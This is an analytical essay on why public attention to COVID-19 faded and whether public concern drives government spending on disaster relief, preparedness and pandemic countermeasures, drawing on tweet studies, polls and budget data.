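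Tweets were more likely to contain anxious words when they linked to articles with more of them. Each additional percentage point of anxious words in the article multiplied the odds by 2.65. Tweets also became less likely to contain anxious words as the death toll grew. Among tweets linking to articles with no anxious words, the odds were about 60 percent lower after the toll passed 133,665 than before it reached 22,253.

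Stevens and colleagues conclude that people became less frightened by alarming news, but their results don't establish this. If people had become numb, the link between anxious language in an article and in the tweet should have weakened as deaths mounted. The researchers estimated six such changes, and none was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The closest (p = 0.06) was for the number of anxious words in tweets that had at least one. The estimated link between an article's anxious language and whether a tweet had any anxious words was stronger late in the year than at the beginning, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

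The cumulative death toll is also a poor way to detect numbness, because it can only go up. It would be associated with anything else that changed during 2020, including better treatments, the election campaign and a decline in anxious language in the articles themselves. The tweets also came from different people each week, so the study could not show whether individuals became calmer. It is decent evidence that people who shared news about the virus wrote less anxiously about it later in the year, but it does little to explain why.

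### Overload and avoidance

Counts of posts and page views can't distinguish avoidance from habituation, because people who stop reading about the virus and people who read about it without alarm will both stop posting about it on Twitter. Overload is just as hard to detect, because an overwhelmed reader might post less or scroll all night.

The distinction matters for anyone trying to warn the public. A habituated audience still sees the warning and may need a new reason to care. An overloaded audience might respond to fewer, clearer messages. People who avoid the news altogether won't see the warning, but might take it seriously if a doctor or friend passed it on.

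Harjuniemi's interviews with 18 Finnish journalists in spring 2022 suggest how these reactions can affect coverage. He attributes the decline in coverage to fatigue with the subject, competition from other stories and changes in the pandemic itself. At first, newsrooms had put nearly everyone on the story, and one managing editor estimated that the pandemic made up half of the newsroom's output. Harjuniemi also cites research on young people in the Netherlands who at first read far more news than usual, then developed "corona fatigue" and returned to their old habits.

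Editors also cut back coverage deliberately. In September 2021 Helsingin Sanomat, Finland's most influential daily, decided to put less emphasis on daily infections and more on deaths, hospital patients and vaccination. A managing editor explained that coverage should suit a time when people were living with the virus. In a count of articles, this would look like lost interest, although the editors were trying to match the coverage to the danger. Finland is a small country with its own press culture, and journalists may remember their decisions as more carefully reasoned than they were. But American newsrooms faced the same choice once vaccines had weakened the link between infections and deaths.

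### How far the danger really fell

Much of the decline in attention during the first half of 2021 was reasonable. Deaths fell from 3,136 a day in January to 342 in June, a drop of 89 percent, and the virus went from the country's leading cause of death to its seventh. According to USAFacts, half the population was fully vaccinated by the end of July. Gallup's figure fell more slowly than deaths, from 22 percent in January to 20 percent in April and 8 percent in June. Gallup noted in April that Americans were mostly satisfied with the vaccine rollout and less worried about catching the virus than at any time since the pandemic began.

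Less than half as many Americans named the virus in January 2022 as in April 2020, though a similar number of people were dying. A fall in danger may also explain part of this gap, because vaccinated people had much less to fear than in 2020. By 2022 a large share of the deaths were among unvaccinated people. Medical Xpress cites a KFF estimate that vaccination could have prevented 60 percent of adult deaths from the virus since June 2021, or about 234,000.

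Vaccines are a better reason to worry less about oneself than to rank COVID-19 lower among the country's problems, which is what Gallup asked about. If anything, a death is a stronger reason to call COVID-19 a national problem when a free vaccine could have prevented it. Vaccines also can't explain the drop in concern in January 2021, when few people had received one. At most, people may have been less concerned then because they expected to be vaccinated soon.

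The rebound in August 2021 is evidence that Americans had not become permanently numb to the pandemic. After 17 months of pandemic news, the share naming the virus more than tripled in two months. People who had stopped following the news or reacting to it would not have responded so quickly. Some may well have been tired of the subject but still ready to pay attention when the danger grew.

### Online discussion in 2021

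*Three dimensions of COVID-19 risk perceptions and their socioeconomic correlates* (Qiao, Li and colleagues, 2022) provides further evidence that people kept responding to the danger. The researchers analyzed 502 million tweets sent from the United States by 4.9 million users in 2020 and 2021. For each day, they calculated what share of the people tweeting about the pandemic used words from each of three lists, covering the chance of harm ("risk", "unsafe"), its severity ("death", "suffering"), and negative emotions ("scared", "panic").

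In 2020 this talk peaked months before cases and deaths, which reached their highest levels of the year at the end of December. Words about the chance of harm and about negative emotions peaked around March 11, when there were few confirmed cases, and dropped within a month. Words about severity peaked in the week of May 28, when the death toll passed 100,000.

In 2021 all three measures generally rose and fell with cases and deaths, especially when the Delta and Omicron variants were spreading. Negative emotions rose and fell about a month before the epidemic did, and talk of severity about a month after. Qiao and colleagues suggest that, after an initial panic, people had learned to judge the risk from the data.

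They reached this conclusion by comparing lines on a chart, without a statistical test of how closely the lines matched. The measures also count only people who were tweeting about the pandemic, so attention could shrink to a few frightened users without lowering the score. Some words on the lists, such as "believe", "cancel" and "judge", are doubtful signs of perceived risk because they have many other uses. A tweet that only reports the day's deaths also counts as a judgment of severity.

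The study still weakens the idea that Americans grew steadily more numb as deaths accumulated. Emotional language fell sharply in the spring of 2020, long before most of the deaths, and then became more responsive to the epidemic in its second year. The initial shock may instead have worn off within weeks, leaving a smaller reaction more proportionate to the danger.

That reaction did not match the threat everywhere. Twitter users wrote slightly less about the severity of the disease in counties where more residents were Black (a correlation of −0.20), although Qiao and colleagues cite figures showing that Black Americans died of COVID-19 at 2.4 times the rate of white Americans. Users also wrote less about risk in counties with more uninsured people. These correlations are weak, and people with urgent worries about work or rent may have tweeted about those instead.

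### Whether less attention meant less caution

Researchers often assume that people who stop paying attention also stop protecting themselves. Stevens and colleagues propose desensitization as an explanation for why Americans ignored public health advice, but they measured words in tweets, not behavior. Gozzi and colleagues warn that saturation could make people less willing to take precautions, but leave testing this to later research.

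Attention and caution probably do not always fall together. Someone who began working from home and wearing a mask in March 2020 could keep doing both out of habit without reading another article about the virus. Getting vaccinated is a precaution that can reduce attention, because vaccinated people are safer and have less reason to follow the news. Gallup's figure reached its 2021 low of 8 percent in June, when nearly half the country was fully vaccinated.

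Close attention doesn't guarantee caution either. In November 2021, 7 percent of Republicans and 6 percent of Democrats named immunization as the country's most urgent health problem. Most of those Democrats meant that too many people were refusing the vaccine, while most of those Republicans objected to vaccine mandates.

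## Whether public concern leads to protection

Public concern about a danger is neither necessary nor sufficient for government protection. It is hard to tell whether public attention changes policy, because a deadly disaster attracts both news coverage and government money. Coverage and spending would rise and fall together even if neither affected the other.

### How competing news affects disaster relief

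In May 1999 a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people. On the same day a student shot six classmates at a high school near Atlanta, a month after the Columbine massacre. American network news covered the shooting but not the storm, and the US government sent the storm's victims no relief. A year earlier, a storm had killed 250 people in India when there was less other news. The networks reported it, and two days later the American ambassador declared a disaster, which released aid.

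Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, looked for the same pattern in about 5,000 natural disasters abroad between 1968 and 2002. The United States sent relief to about a fifth of them, and the evening news covered about a tenth.

The economists needed something that changed how much news coverage a disaster got without changing the disaster. They used the Olympics, which take up time in a half-hour broadcast and whose dates are unrelated to when earthquakes happen. Their second measure was "news pressure", the number of minutes broadcasts gave their top three stories, averaged over the 40 days after a disaster. On the day O.J. Simpson was acquitted in 1995, those stories took up 16 and a half minutes. The comparison also controlled for country, type of disaster, year and month, since floods and the Olympics both tend to happen at certain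 times of year.

| Competing news | Change in chance of coverage | Change in chance of relief |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster during the Olympics | −5 points | −6 points |
| 2.4 more minutes on the top three stories | −4 points | −3 points |

Dividing the change in relief by the change in coverage gives the effect of a news story. Each extra minute of news pressure lowered the chance of coverage by 1.63 percentage points and the chance of relief by 1.19 points, which implies that coverage raised the chance of relief by about 73 points (1.19 ÷ 1.63). Using both measures together, Eisensee and Strömberg estimated an effect of 68 points. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 25 points, and it applies only to disasters whose coverage depends on how much other news there is. The average effect across all disasters is probably no more than 16 points, because the worst catastrophes get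 relief whether or not television covers them and many small ones get none either way.

They also estimated that a disaster during the Olympics had to kill about three times as many people as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of relief. A disaster when news pressure was highest had to kill about six times as many as one when it was lowest.

This method fails if the Olympics affect relief in another way, such as by distracting the officials who approve it. Leaving out the summer Games that caused political disputes, such as the boycotted Games of 1980, made no difference. Dropping the busiest third of each year's news gave a similar but much less precise estimate. A slow news week on television is unlikely to make an ambassador more generous except through news coverage, so the causal claim is strong.

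The networks also favored some kinds of disaster, reporting around 30 percent of earthquakes and volcanic disasters but less than 5 percent of epidemics, droughts and food shortages. The economists estimated that a food shortage would have to kill about 39,000 people for every one killed by a volcano to have the same chance of coverage. That figure extrapolates a statistical model very far, since the data include only 38 food shortages, but food shortages clearly had to kill more people than volcanoes to have the same chance.

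The study does not show that public concern moved the officials. Viewers may have demanded aid, but an ambassador may also have wanted good publicity or taken a news report as a sign that Americans would care. The decisions were also small and concerned foreign countries, and an ambassador could release only $25,000 at first.

### What voters reward

Voters can directly reward a president's party for relief after domestic disasters. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending in American counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control, brought no detectable gain.

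Preparedness nonetheless seems to have been a bargain. Healy and Malhotra estimated its value in these steps:

1. Raising preparedness spending by 1 percent over two four-year election cycles cost about $6.7 million.
2. It reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105 percent.
3. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so the saving was about $49.4 million.
4. $49.4 million ÷ $6.7 million is about $7.37 saved for each dollar spent.

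Flood barriers last longer than one presidential term. Counting the savings from later years raises the value of a dollar spent to about $15, assuming 4 percent annual interest and 6 percent annual wear.

The $15 figure is often quoted without its uncertainty. The published standard error implies that savings in the first cycle could plausibly range from about $1.60 to $13 per dollar spent. The estimate is also an average over projects the government chose to fund. If it funded the best ones first, additional spending would save less per dollar than that average.

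Voters did not reward preparedness projects even when they started and finished within a single presidential term. This suggests that voters ignore preparedness not only because its benefits arrive after the president has left office. Relief payments to individuals won votes, but relief spending on shared needs such as clearing debris did not. People may notice a check more than a cleared road, which could also explain why they overlook preparedness.

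Other researchers think voters are less shortsighted than this. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which summarizes a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, argues that legislators underestimate support for preparedness. WashU (2021) describes research by Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino that attributes opposition to such spending to a lack of information about its advantages, not a lack of experience with disasters. These findings are compatible with the election results. A voter may favor flood control when a researcher asks about it but not know whether the president funded any nearby, so a president still gains more support from that voter by sending relief money.

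### Spending on terrorism and on pandemics

The United States has no official total for its counterterrorism spending. The White House budget office published a yearly count of homeland security spending but stopped in fiscal 2018. The best estimate for the years after September 11 is in the Stimson Center's *Counterterrorism Spending*, by a group of former officials and outside experts. It estimates that the country spent $2.8 trillion from fiscal 2002 through 2017, with annual spending peaking at $260 billion in 2008 and falling to $175 billion in 2017.

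The official figure for preparing against disease is much smaller. The *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026), from the health department's emergency agency, the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response, puts spending on vaccines, drugs, tests and related work at $6.7 billion in fiscal 2025.

| | Counterterrorism, 2017 | Medical countermeasures, 2025 |
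|---|---|---|
| Amount | $175 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Included | Homeland security, the wars in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, and some foreign aid | Research, approval, purchase and stockpiling by four health agencies |
| Left out | Classified programs and some military spending | Military programs and emergency appropriations |

Some of the "pandemic" money is for counterterrorism, because the health agencies also prepare for anthrax, nerve gas and nuclear attacks. The counterterrorism total also includes spending for other purposes. It covers wars that had other aims, and the Stimson Center found that agencies sometimes relabeled existing programs as counterterrorism because it was a priority.

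The totals also differ in that the counterterrorism figure includes emergency war spending, while the health figure excludes money from the emergency laws Congress passed during COVID-19. Those laws provided more than $4 trillion, mostly as relief for households, businesses and local governments.

Regular budgets are a better measure of lasting preparation. The 2020 figures below are the amounts Congress approved in December 2019, just before the pandemic. The 2025 and 2026 figures come from ASPR (2026). The 2027 figure is the amount requested in ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026), plus salaries that the request moves elsewhere.

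| Program ($ million) | 2020 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced research and development | 562 | 1,015 | 1,050 | 760 |
| Project BioShield (late-stage development and purchases) | 735 | 825 | 850 | 725 |
| Strategic National Stockpile | 705 | 980 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Pandemic influenza | 260 | 315 | 308 | 308 |
| Total | 2,262 | 3,135 | 3,208 | 2,793 |

Funding for these programs grew 42 percent between 2020 and 2026, or a little over a tenth after inflation. Counterterrorism spending, by contrast, was 16 times its 2001 level by 2008. The 2027 request would cut funding for the programs to slightly below its 2020 level after inflation. It would also end $240 million in grants that help hospitals prepare for emergencies, but put $327 million into a program that mainly maintains a reserve of drug ingredients.

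The Congressional Research Service's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) Funding Overview* reports that the CDC's funding also rose in fiscal 2022 and 2023 and fell in 2024.

The health agencies say they need far more. ASPR puts the need at $66.9 billion for 2025 through 2029, which is $33.5 billion more than they would get if funding stayed at the level the president proposed for 2026. Congress gave ASPR's main programs about $675 million more than he proposed, so the gap is closer to $31.5 billion if Congress keeps those programs at the 2026 level. The agencies estimated their needs without weighing them against other uses of the money. Prashant Yadav of the Council on Foreign Relations told CIDRAP that the document containing the estimates lacks a cohesive plan (*Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*).

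### Why deaths per dollar is an incomplete test

The Stimson Center counts 100 people killed by jihadist terrorists in the United States between the September 11 attacks and 2017, which works out to $28 billion of counterterrorism spending per death. If a pandemic like COVID-19 occurs once a century and kills a million Americans, the $6.7 billion for medical countermeasures works out to $670,000 per expected death.

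Comparing threats by spending per death counts the people who die, when it should count the people the money saves. A program that prevented every attack would have an infinite cost per death. Counting deaths also leaves out economic damage, injuries and fear.

A better measure is how many deaths an additional dollar would prevent. Suppose spending another $1 billion a year on vaccines and stockpiles would cut the toll of that once-a-century pandemic by 5 percent. That would prevent an average of 500 deaths a year, at $2 million per death prevented. To match that price, $175 billion of counterterrorism spending would have to prevent 87,500 deaths a year, equivalent to stopping an attack as deadly as September 11 every 12 days.

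The 5 percent is invented, and nobody knows the true figure. If it were half of one percent, each prevented death would cost $20 million, and counterterrorism would still have to stop about three attacks the size of September 11 every year to prevent as many deaths per dollar. That is a good reason to move some money to pandemic preparedness, but it doesn't show which counterterrorism programs to cut, because some may be far more effective than the average.

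### Why COVID-19 left little demand for prevention

In 2021 the Biden administration drew up a $65 billion plan to prepare for future pandemics. Negotiators in Congress repeatedly cut the spending bill that would have paid for part of it, leaving only about $2.7 billion for pandemics, and the bill then died in the Senate. The public objected little. Most Americans still called infectious disease a critical threat in early 2022, but by 2026 almost nobody named disease as the country's most important problem. People evidently agree that pandemics are dangerous when a pollster asks, but don't treat them as a priority.

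One suggested reason is that COVID-19 had no villain. This extends Sunstein's argument about why Americans reacted much more strongly to Osama bin Laden than to climate change. Consistent with this, people in Friedman's 2017 survey gave biological terrorism a higher priority than pandemics. But many Americans believed that someone had made the virus, so for them COVID-19 did have a villain. Perhaps blaming a villain makes people want punishment more than better vaccines. No poll has tested whether people who blame someone for the pandemic want more spending on prevention, so this explanation is a conjecture.

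Pandemic prevention may also get less support because it is dull. Hunting terrorists makes exciting news, while improving ventilation and testing farmworkers for flu do not. This explanation is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it. Much of counterterrorism, such as scanning luggage and guarding buildings, is also dull, and Congress paid for it anyway.

People may also be tired of the subject. The pandemic dominated life for two years, and many would rather not think about it again, much as some British opponents of Brexit don't want to reopen that debate. Attention fell, but it would also have fallen if people had decided the danger was over or become more worried about prices. The polls can't distinguish between these explanations, so this too is a guess.

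There is better evidence that politicians get no credit for preventing disasters. Healy and Malhotra found this pattern for floods and storms. It probably applies even more to pandemics, because residents can see a levee hold back a river, but no one can see a pandemic that was prevented. However, no one has run the same test on pandemic spending.

The record in Congress offers some evidence that partisan conflict is a cause. Congress renewed the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2006, the main law on health emergencies, in 2013 and 2019, but many of its provisions expired in September 2023. The American Hospital Association reported that a House committee passed the renewal bills along party lines, with Democrats objecting that the bills did nothing about drug shortages. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2024), Republican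 leaders on the committee thought drug shortages were outside the law's scope, and Democrats introduced a bill of their own.

Neither party opposed preparing for pandemics, but they disagreed over what else to put in the bill. In December 2024, negotiators added a renewal of the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act (PAHPA) to a large spending bill, which collapsed after Donald Trump and Elon Musk attacked it, mostly over other matters. The version that passed left out the renewal. Murphy (2026), in *The Future of PAHPA and National Public Health Preparedness*, attributes the slow progress to the size of the legislation. In February 2026, GHTC (2026), a coalition that promotes global health technology, welcomed a new bipartisan effort.

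The lapse matters less than it may seem, because Congress can fund a program after its authorization expires. The Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2025) notes that Congress did so for several of these programs. In 2022, Congress also passed the PREVENT Pandemics Act, which made some COVID-19 response programs permanent and created a White House office for pandemic policy.

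The last common explanation is budget fatigue. After spending trillions on COVID-19, legislators may have felt that they had already spent enough on pandemics. Axios (2024) reported that a March 2024 spending package slightly increased funding for preparedness programs while taking back $4.3 billion in COVID-19 money that Republicans called unnecessary. This fits the explanation, though legislators could cancel leftover emergency funds and still be willing to pay for preparedness.

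More recent budgets fit it less well. For 2026, the president requested $2.8 billion for ASPR and proposed ending the hospital grants. Congress kept the grants and provided $3.7 billion, slightly more than the year before, according to ASPR. Legislators were willing to protect existing programs despite little public pressure, but not to expand them on the scale of the 2021 plan. Lack of political credit explains that reluctance at least as well as fatigue does.

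### What outrage has bought

Public alarm has sometimes led to useful protection. After the September 11 attacks, Hurricane Katrina and fears of a bird flu pandemic in 2005, a 2006 law created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which pays companies to develop drugs and vaccines that have few other buyers. The Global Health Technologies Coalition (GHTC), which lobbies for this kind of funding, credits BARDA with advancing at least 127 COVID-19 products. That count doesn't show how many worked, but BARDA did help pay for several of the main vaccines. The bird flu pandemic never came, but the agency created partly in response to it helped the country respond to COVID-19 in 2020.

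Congress shaped later versions of the law around recent outbreaks. The Congressional Research Service connects the 2013 renewal's provisions for children to the H1N1 pandemic, which hit children hard, and the 2019 renewal's infectious disease programs to Ebola and Zika. Legislating this way lets Congress act while the public is concerned, but it can leave the country preparing for a repeat of the previous outbreak.

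The same outrage can lead to both good and bad measures. After September 11, the government required stronger cockpit doors and put thousands more armed marshals on flights. In a 2008 study, Mueller and Stewart estimated that the doors cost about $800,000 per life saved and the marshals about $180 million. Both figures depend on uncertain assumptions about how many hijackings would otherwise occur, but the second is more than 200 times the first, so even large errors would probably not change which measure is the better value.

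Alarm about one danger can also reduce spending on another. Healy and Malhotra found that spending on preparedness for floods, hurricanes and earthquakes fell from $1.59 per person in the three years before the 2000 election to 53 cents in the three years before the 2004 election, apparently because priorities had shifted to terrorism. Hurricane Katrina struck the following year, though more spending in those three years might not have saved New Orleans, since levees take a long time to build.

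### Who should set priorities

If news and elections push money toward the wrong dangers, one remedy is to give experts more control. In 1993 Stephen Breyer, then a federal judge, proposed a small group of civil servants who would compare risks across agencies and direct effort where it would save the most lives. Kuran and Sunstein's account of availability cascades supports this approach, because officials with some distance from public opinion could wait for a scare to pass before writing rules.

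Eisensee and Strömberg argue that if politicians follow a public that learns about foreign disasters only from television, aid will depend on what else is in the news, such as the Simpson trial. They add that insulating officials from voters would make decisions steadier but officials less accountable.

Insulating officials from public pressure may not work. The ambassadors who decided on disaster relief were appointed, not elected, but television still influenced them. Agencies also have their own interests, and any agency is likely to see its work as underfunded. In their 2026 budget estimate, the health agencies proposed raising BARDA's funding from $1.8 billion to $13.7 billion in a single year, though they may be right about the danger.

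The main argument against letting experts set priorities is that they have no special authority on values. Friedman argues that reasonable people can disagree about which victims most deserve protection and what government is responsible for. He thinks anyone who considers the public's priorities misguided should engage with the values behind them instead of just correcting people's facts. An agency that ranked dangers by deaths alone would be overruling the public on a moral question.

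These arguments apply to different decisions. Voters have a strong claim to decide whether preventing a murder is worth more than preventing an accident. They have a much weaker claim to decide whether cockpit doors work better than air marshals, or to underfund flood control because its benefits are hard to see. In those cases the public and the experts want the same result, and the experts know more about how to achieve it.

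Pandemic preparedness mostly belongs with those cases. Friedman's respondents ranked pandemics much higher on unfairness to victims and government responsibility than on spending. Steady funding that didn't depend on the latest outbreak would therefore fit the public's values reasonably well, even if few voters gave anyone credit for it.
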